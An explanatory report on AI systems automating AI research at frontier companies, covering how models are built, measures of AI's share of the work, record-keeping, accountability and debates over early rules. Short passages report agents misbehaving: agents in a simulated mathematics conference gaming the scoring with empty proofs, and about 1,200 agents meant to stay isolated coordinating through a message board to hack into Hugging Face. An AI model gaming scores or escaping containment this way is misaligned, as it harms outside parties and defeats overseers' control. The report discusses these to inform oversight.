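# Governing AI-driven AI research before it becomes autonomous: records, oversight and accountability

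## How AI systems came to take part in building AI systems

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, now depend on it daily. In its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a division of work in which AI systems write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In some projects, the AI systems also propose and test ideas of their own. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal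 research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

In 1964, long before AI systems took part in building AI systems, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than a person would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Experts still disagree about whether present practice is the beginning of anything like that. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop whose participants held widely different views on the question. Some observers think the use of AI in AI research looks like the start of a feedback loop, while others think it is about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

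Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the practice developed in steps at one company. Until 2023 staff wrote their code by hand. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the output into their editors. From 2025 they had agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by running code and using tools. Early coding agents wrote and edited files, and current ones run the code themselves and pass hours of work on to other agents. A person had to handle each chatbot suggestion at least long enough to paste it, but an agent acts first, and a person may not look at the result until hours later.

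### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds good values for the weights. Researchers look for better ways to train, starting with ideas such as a different mix of data, a change to the network's structure, or a more efficient way of doing the same calculation. They usually have more ideas than computing power to test them, so choosing among them is a large part of the job. AI systems can help produce and rank ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

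An idea then needs an experiment. Somebody has to write the code, assemble the data and decide what to compare, usually on a small model first because full-size runs are expensive. Agents now write and debug much of the code. Running the experiment may only require starting a program, but large experiments run on many machines, and somebody has to watch for failures. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix.

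Once smaller experiments have settled the recipe, the company trains the full model, starting with pretraining. The network receives an enormous body of text, which AI systems have already filtered, and predicts each next word. After every batch, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. The British government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* observes that models develop sophisticated abilities from this exercise alone. Agents help to monitor the run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did well at checking training runs but poorly at core software engineering.

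The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each task sits in an environment, software that presents the problem and applies the scoring rule. AI systems now often do the grading, and they also build environments. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone. At this stage one generation of models shapes the next quite directly, since training passes mistakes in the older model's grading on to the newer model.

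During and after training, the company tests what the model can do, whether it behaves as intended, and whether it could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. Agents run many of these tests, draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. Releasing the model to large numbers of users takes a good deal of engineering, and agents help with that too. People still decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

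Few developers have published a breakdown of AI autonomy by kind of task, but *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, includes one. Nine of the model's main contributors graded 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment engineering came out at level 4, where AI works independently towards objectives that people have defined. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm came out at level 2, and no contributor rated either above level 3. These are one team's impressions of its own work, but Anthropic similarly reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

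### A task handed over from start to finish

The simplest form of delegated research is autoresearch, a short loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2026. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, an agent alters the script that trains a model, measures how the altered version performs, and keeps or discards the change. Larger tasks need a fuller brief. In the method set out in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the person supplies an idea, goals, measures of success, constraints and a list of what has already failed. The agent turns these into a detailed plan and runs one experiment after another without waiting for approval, updating a report and a to-do list as it goes. It follows standing rules of good scientific practice, such as changing only one variable per experiment.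 The person sets the direction, reviews the work from time to time and evaluates the results.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a case of this kind on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may come to supervise models more capable than themselves, and a weak model teaching a strong one is a convenient stand-in for that situation. Progress on the problem can also be measured. Let F, the floor, be the weak supervisor's own score, and C, the ceiling, be the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores S after learning from the weak supervisor, the method has recovered (S − F)/(C − F) of the gap.

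Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A group of Claude-based agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The comparison is loose because 800 hours is perhaps ten times what two people work in a week. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Most research questions have no lower and upper limits for scoring set in advance, and it is harder to say how an agent would do on those.

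### What research automation is, and what it is not

Definitions of AI research automation differ in ways that matter for recording it. Chan and colleagues define it as the use of AI to carry out parts of the pipeline of ideas, experiments and analysis, including in research on safety and security. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in improving AI capabilities, which includes designing better chips. A coding assistant that slows its users down, as one study cited by Toner and colleagues found in some cases, would therefore count as automation only under Chan and colleagues' definition. That definition is easier to apply inside a company, because staff can see that an agent did a piece of work long before they can tell whether it sped anything up.

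Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case, in which AI systems design and build their successors without needing human involvement. Anthropic describes it as the point to which present trends lead if they continue far enough, and says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. People could still supervise such a process, even though it would run without them. A company could also hand over nearly all of its coding, testing and monitoring to AI and still fall short of recursive self-improvement if people had to decide what was worth working on. *ZGCM-1* uses the same criterion for the top level of its scale, level 5, at which AI also identifies the research objectives.

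Tests of invention show some of what AI systems still lack. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of that technique's gains. The result is from October 2026 and concerns a single technique, so it is a poor guide to what later models will be able to do.

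A model can also do better at a task without any research. It answers hard questions more accurately when given more time to compute, and it picks up what a user wants over a long conversation. Its weights don't change, so the next user starts with the same model. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey whose title means "recursive self-improvement", applies a test of inheritance, under which an improvement counts only if it leaves a lasting change that later work starts from. An agent that keeps notes on what worked and reads them at the start of its next task is an in-between case. The notes pass the test because they outlast the task, but the underlying model has not changed and nobody has built a successor. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* studies whether this kind of experience carries over from one machine-learning problem to another.

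### Why companies use their strongest models first

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, which means internal deployment ends at release. The broader definition is more useful for governance because staff keep using the model after release and may have permissions that no customer has.

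AI companies use new models internally before release partly because a model works as soon as its training ends, while release has to wait for tests, safeguards and engineering. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. During such a period the company has a better research tool than anyone can buy, and its staff are unusually well placed to use it. They know the model's strengths and weaknesses, as Toner and colleagues point out, and AI research is the work they understand best.

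Companies also have a financial reason to use their models internally. AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that can do part of that work may be worth more to a company in house than it would earn from customers. Stix and colleagues add a competitive motive, since a company that releases its best model also lets its rivals use it. They expected companies to hold back more of their strongest systems for this reason, perhaps permanently, but they based this forecast on incentives and had little public evidence for it. Companies can also delay release for other reasons. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues attribute to caution.

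The model that staff use may differ from the one customers later receive. Researchers often experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An agent that does research also needs access to computing power and code, and it could in principle have permission to change training data or the tools that monitor it. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of which permissions companies granted. A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover this earlier use, and by then the model may have spent months helping to build the next one.

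### Who is involved, and what they need to know

Researchers and engineers give agents their tasks and are closest to the results. Safety teams look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and design the safeguards. Executives allocate computing power, decide whether to train, pause or release a model, and answer to the board. Outside evaluators test models independently of the company. One of them, AISI, tests how well AI systems conduct AI research on their own. Regulators write and enforce rules, but at the start of 2026 they had little information about research automation. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of it depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish.

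All of these people need to know how a model came about, how much better it is than earlier ones, and what risks it carries. Automation makes a model's history harder to reconstruct from memory, because earlier models may have written the code, filtered the data and graded the answers. If one of those models is later found to have a flaw, the company has to find everything it worked on. The size of the improvement matters because a faster pace leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. An account of the risks has to cover the model's use inside the company, where it may have wider access and fewer safeguards than it will have outside. But AI systems also leave extensive logs and other intermediate output, which Chan and colleagues note can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

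### Documentation and accountability

Accountability means that a particular person must explain what happened to somebody entitled to ask, and must face consequences if the explanation is not good enough. Suppose an agent sets up a filter that removes too much from the training data, and the new model turns out unsafe as a result. A good log will show which agent wrote the filter, when, and on whose instructions, but not who should have checked it or what consequences that person should face. The agent cannot face consequences such as losing a job or reputation. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how responsibility attaches to work that no human did by hand, but a company can decide before the work starts who will be accountable for it.

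Keeping complete records does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that did not establish anything, and others copied it. Still others reported the trick, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The experiment ran in isolation, so the organisers could safely let it continue. It had a monitor, a channel for complaints and a full record of events, but nobody had the duty to read the complaints in time to act on them. Responsibility without records is also insufficient, because a company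 could dismiss the manager in charge and still not know what to repair.

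## The argument for setting rules early, and the objections to it

The argument that companies should assign duties, start keeping records and set stopping conditions now, while people still direct the research, depends on four premises. AI's share of research can rise within months. Some evidence is lost unless somebody collects it at the time. Institutions change more slowly than the research does. And people who write rules late will write them under competitive pressure, with less understanding of the work.

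The argument for setting rules early reflects a general problem in technology policy, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A former frontier-company researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described the same problem, saying that limits set too early could handicap useful work and limits set too late would be useless. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Record-keeping rules fit that advice because a company can drop a rule that proves pointless, but may be unable to recover records it never made.

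### How fast AI's share can rise

The figures showing a rise from 1% to 26% in five months come from one company, Anthropic, measuring its own work, and the trend could flatten. GovAI gives some reasons to expect it to continue. AI research happens mostly on computers, it often has clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on it. A better model can also join the research almost immediately, whereas factories have to produce a better chip before anyone can use it.

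Sceptics reply that the acceleration may stall. Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Experiments also need computing power. GovAI reports that if they need proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments scale this way. Field and colleagues found doubts about explosive growth in 16 of their 25 interviews, although only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

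These doubts about the speed of progress do not contradict the premise, which is about who does the work. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026 even though AI wrote most of its production code. A company in that position still has data filters and training code that no person wrote, and still needs to know where they came from. The case for acting quickly would weaken if AI's share of the work stopped rising. Companies would then have more time to write their rules, though they would have wasted some effort on records.

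### Evidence that nobody can collect later

A company can measure how much AI speeds up a task only if it knows how long the task took without AI, and before long nobody does the task without it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI in August 2026 were at their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. A comparison with 2023 would depend on whether old logs happen to contain the numbers. GovAI also wants companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for the AI systems that do research. A company whose accounts combine the two kinds of computing may struggle to separate them years later.

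Without a baseline, a company may also be slow to notice a change. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, in which the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

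Reasons for decisions are even easier to lose. A log records what an agent did, but not why a research lead chose one training recipe over another or accepted a worrying test result. People leave, forget, and remember their judgments differently once they know the outcome. A newer model's explanation of an older model's choice would be a guess. Other evidence is easier to preserve, since a company that stores a model's weights can test the model again years later. The premise therefore supports collecting baselines and reasons early more than it supports requiring staff to write everything down.

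One objection to record-keeping is that writing down reasons takes up the time of scarce staff. Among the safety goals Anthropic (2026) published in February is a comprehensive, centralised record of its critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. That would save reading time, but a central account of how to build a frontier model would also be attractive to thieves. Restricting access reduces the danger, and a company need not publish everything it keeps. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its published reports for reasons that include intellectual property and public safety. A harder problem is that courts can demand existing records, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody write down why the company accepted a risk.

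### Slow institutions and fast ones

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company watches for and what it will do when they appear. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Two years after Anthropic's first version, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. By then the companies had moved from chatbots to agents. GovAI expects legal and physical safeguards to take years to build, and advises governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

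Measurement can also lag behind model development. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help judge the biological risks from its models, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish.

Governments can act quickly when they already have the necessary powers. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. Both cases involved products that companies were offering to customers. Research agents inside a company are much harder for officials to see, and GovAI finds that current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify what to report.

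Companies change their own rules faster still. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. The slowness of rule-making is therefore a better argument for early legislation than for early company policy, which a company can improve or weaken in weeks.

### Competitive pressure and lost expertise

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower, safer pace. Each gains ground by racing if its rival slows down, and avoids losing ground by racing if its rival races, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed together. In June 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling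 for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

Companies were already competing in 2023, so setting rules early does not avoid this pressure. The argument for early rules depends on the pressure growing, and there is some reason to think it will. A company gives up more by pausing when its next model promises a larger lead. Anthropic's share sale, which raised more than $81 billion according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also gave it many new owners with an interest in growth.

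GovAI also expects people to lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems as they do less of the research. This forecast is plausible, since skills fade without practice. People who write rules later will know less about the daily work but more about how AI systems misbehave. In 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the company Hugging Face. Someone drafting a containment rule in 2023 would probably not have anticipated that agents would coordinate this way.

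### Whether anyone can know the right rules yet

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 11 current or former researchers at frontier companies, nine academics, and five people from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk from AI arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants expressed the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

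The interviewees agreed much less about what to do. Field and colleagues asked them about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. Some pointed out that a limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and that an easily measured limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without unacceptable surveillance. One frontier-company researcher thought any threshold set now would look silly in hindsight and might block useful progress. Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far research automation has gone.

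The sample is skewed towards people who already took the subject seriously. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. The interviewers reached ten of them through personal networks and recommendations, and many of the rest had published on related topics. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The objections to red lines do not depend on the sample, however, and Anthropic has encountered one in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either.

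This uncertainty is a serious problem for stopping conditions, which require a forecast of which capabilities will be dangerous and how to detect them. It matters less for roles and records, because a company can name the person responsible for a training run, and record the reasons for that person's decisions, without knowing what the model will be able to do. Early stopping conditions can include a review date and name someone to decide doubtful cases, but they then rely heavily on that person's judgment.

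### Rules that a company can withdraw

Anthropic's original framework consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause.

The company's reasons were that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that the US government had been slow to act on safety, and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report as a further reason that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had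 reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any stopping rule has this problem if the company that must stop also decides whether the condition for stopping is met.

The commitment had been weaker than it looked, because a footnote had always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they note that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. On balance, they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new risk reports, in which Anthropic uses stated evidence to argue how large the risks from its models are, but objected that the company still largely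 assesses its own work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher, arguing that the policy had always neglected the harm that present systems do and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

The dispute resumed on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center cited the withdrawn commitments and also accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage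 and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic's February explanation answers the charge about the commitments, if one accepts that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but it does not address the charges about investors and lobbying. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models; it also delayed training its next one (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without a written promise, but outsiders then cannot tell in advance when it will.

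The episode is strong evidence against relying on rules that companies set for themselves, but weaker evidence against writing rules early. Because the old policy was public, critics could compare the two texts and see which promise had been removed. Any records staff made under the old policy also outlast it. But a rule that has to hold under pressure needs somebody outside the company to enforce it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

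### Halt, slow down, govern or leave it to companies

Some people think such research should stop. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". An open letter from his institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has drawn over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a record of how a company built it offers little protection. A halt would still need records of what each data centre is running, so that inspectors could confirm the research had stopped. The main difficulty with a halt is that anyone who cheated might gain a large lead.

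Others want the ability to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. To slow down together, companies would have to measure the same things in the same way and let inspectors check the results without exposing trade secrets to rivals. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, for example, an inspector would need to know when a model finished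 training and when it was first used to work on its successor.

GovAI's proposals would let the research proceed under conditions. Governments could require regular reports, place auditors inside companies, and limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. Records would have to be continuous and reach someone who could intervene while the work was still going on. Supporters of a halt can object that people may not be able to read and act on reports fast enough. GovAI also warns that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

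The case for leaving the matter to companies is that they understand the work best and can correct a bad rule quickly, while a mistaken law may stay in force for years. Delay also carries risks. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns, but he considers the need to build defences against dangerous AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But if companies decide alone, they will keep the records that serve their own purposes. They have a commercial reason to trace a flaw from one model to the next, because it could damage their products, but much less reason to record why an executive went ahead despite a warning.

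## How much of the research AI does

AI's share of the work is the fraction of a company's research and development that AI systems carry out over a stated period. To calculate it, the company has to choose a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a researcher spends an hour choosing an experiment, an agent spends ten hours writing 2,000 lines of code and running the experiment, and the researcher spends two more hours interpreting the results. The company could truthfully report AI's share as 100% if it counts lines of code, 77% if it counts hours (10 of 13), 50% if it counts tasks (two of four), or zero if it counts decisions about what to study.

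Code is the easiest of these to count. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Journalists reported different numbers from the same document. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's said "over 90%". The share depends on what the company counts, such as whether it includes throwaway scripts, and on who gets credit for a line that Claude wrote and a person corrected.

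When AI already writes 80% or 90% of the code, that share also has little room to rise. Agents could take over choosing most experiments in the next year without changing it. Anthropic reported that its engineers were each shipping eight times as much code as before, but that may be simply because agents write longer programs. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of the job does not speed up.

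### A list of tasks and a scale

To work out what share of the tasks AI does, a company first needs a list of them. Economists who study automation usually take theirs from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI researcher does. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI therefore proposed a more detailed list for this field in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*.

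The list has six categories, which roughly follow a project from start to finish: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training and the machines, analysing results, and communicating them. The categories are divided into subcategories, which contain more than sixty tasks. One subcategory of "run", for example, is watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and bringing the run back to a healthy state. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It divided work that depends on judgement especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe. The number of entries in a category therefore reflects how finely Epoch AI divided it and is a poor guide to how much work the category contains.

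Epoch AI then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from automation level 0 (AL0) to 5 (AL5).

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | The same work in the same way |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
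| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct the course, approve the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

When a training run crashes overnight, an engineer at AL0 finds the fault unaided. At AL1 the engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. At AL2 the engineer has the chatbot write a script to sort the logs, then reads them and works out the cause. At AL3 the engineer tells an agent to test the network and then the memory, reviews the results and decides on the repair. At AL4 the engineer asks the agent to find out why the run crashed and fix it, then checks the fix before restarting. The Anthropic engineer who gave Claude access to the crashing machines and little else was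 working at about AL4. At AL5 the agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run, possibly without anyone hearing about it.

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for governance because the agent takes over the decisions within a task from the person. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, including about the direction of research. But an AL4 rating applies to a single task, so an agent can lead the repair of a crashed run without deciding what the company should train.

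Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. The list also describes how people do research, and AI systems may do it differently. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found. If agents share results another way, memo-writing may disappear without anyone having automated it, and a count of automated tasks would not reflect the change.

### Anthropic's index

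Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", 2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, which consisted of Slack messages and other documents. It grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, from broad kinds of work down to narrow ones, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned an automation level.

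According to the index, Claude led about 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated or took a larger role on over 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous on none of it. By subtraction, at least 64% or so of the work was at exactly AL3, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. The rise in the share Claude led took about six months, slightly longer than the five months in GovAI's account.

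A rise in the index from 1% to 26% could come from a modest change across the scale, because the index counts a kind of work as AI-led only once it reaches AL4. If all the newly led work had been at AL3 in February, moving it up one level would have raised the company's average by only a quarter of a level. However, the average treats a step from AL0 to AL1 as equal to the step at which an agent starts making the decisions. Publishing the share of work at every level, along with the headline figure, lets readers see both how much work has become AI-led and how work has shifted across the scale.

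The result also depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. AI could lead in half of the 378 narrowest categories while those categories took up only a tenth of the company's effort. Weighting by staff hours could correct for this, but it could also make AI's share fall just because agents were doing more. Work that an agent leads uses few human hours, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort as agents take over the rest. Fixed weights, taken from a year before agents did much of the work, would avoid this problem, but they would slowly go out of date.

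According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly. It calls them prototypes and acknowledges that companies still lack a common method and independent verification, so nobody can yet say whether 26% is high or low for a frontier company.

### A model that rates itself

One objection to the index is that one Claude model gathered the evidence and another gave the grade, and similar models may make similar mistakes. If Claude tends to accept an agent's confident summary as proof that the agent finished the job, both models would overstate what AI did. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, although it is hard to say whether a high figure would help or hurt the company, since it may please investors and alarm regulators.

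The choice of records could distort the result no matter who rated them. Agents log nearly everything they do, while researchers may settle a question in conversation and write nothing down. A sample of written records therefore probably underrepresents the work people do in conversation or in their heads, much of which is choosing what to try next.

Asking staff would capture some of this. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes an August 2025 study in which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length and examined data on their use of its coding agent. But staff answers are not a dependable standard either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size,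 the coarseness of the questions and their framing. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A better response to the objection is to check Claude's ratings against other evidence. People could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and the company could publish how often the two agreed. The ratings could also be checked against telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps of events, such as how many messages a person sent while an agent was working. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, compared a model's labels with telemetry.

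If a newer Claude model does the rating next year, a change in the index could come from the work or from the rater. The company can separate the two by having the new model regrade the old tasks, but only if it has kept the tasks and the evidence about them as well as the scores.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. How much the public will learn from them is uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI was not yet making major advances entirely on its own in the parts of model training that matter most. This is consistent with the index's finding of no work at AL5,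 but it does not show whether the 26% figure is accurate.

### Agent time, spending and interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures, also from September 2026, come mainly from logs of how its research staff use coding agents. In mid-August, the research organisation's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This total adds together the running time of agents working in parallel. OpenAI found that a growing number of researchers ran four or more at once, including subagents started by their agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total of human labour.

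Agents thus accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76% of the combined time. This does not mean that OpenAI had automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic, because the amount of useful work an agent does in an hour varies widely. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a night repeating an approach that cannot work. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, to include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its logs cover most but not all agent use.

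Spending has similar problems as a measure, although it gives agents and salaries a common unit. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, up from only modest use at the start of the year. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. OpenAI valued the computing at the prices its customers pay, which may be well above its own costs. If it halved those prices, measured spending would fall by half even if the agents did the same work. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, so a few heavy users could raise the company's average while most people's work stayed the same.

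How a company divides its computing can also show what its research is for. IT之家 reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12% when counting only AI-based research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and safety research often needs less computing. Wheatley reports that Anthropic also considers computing one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

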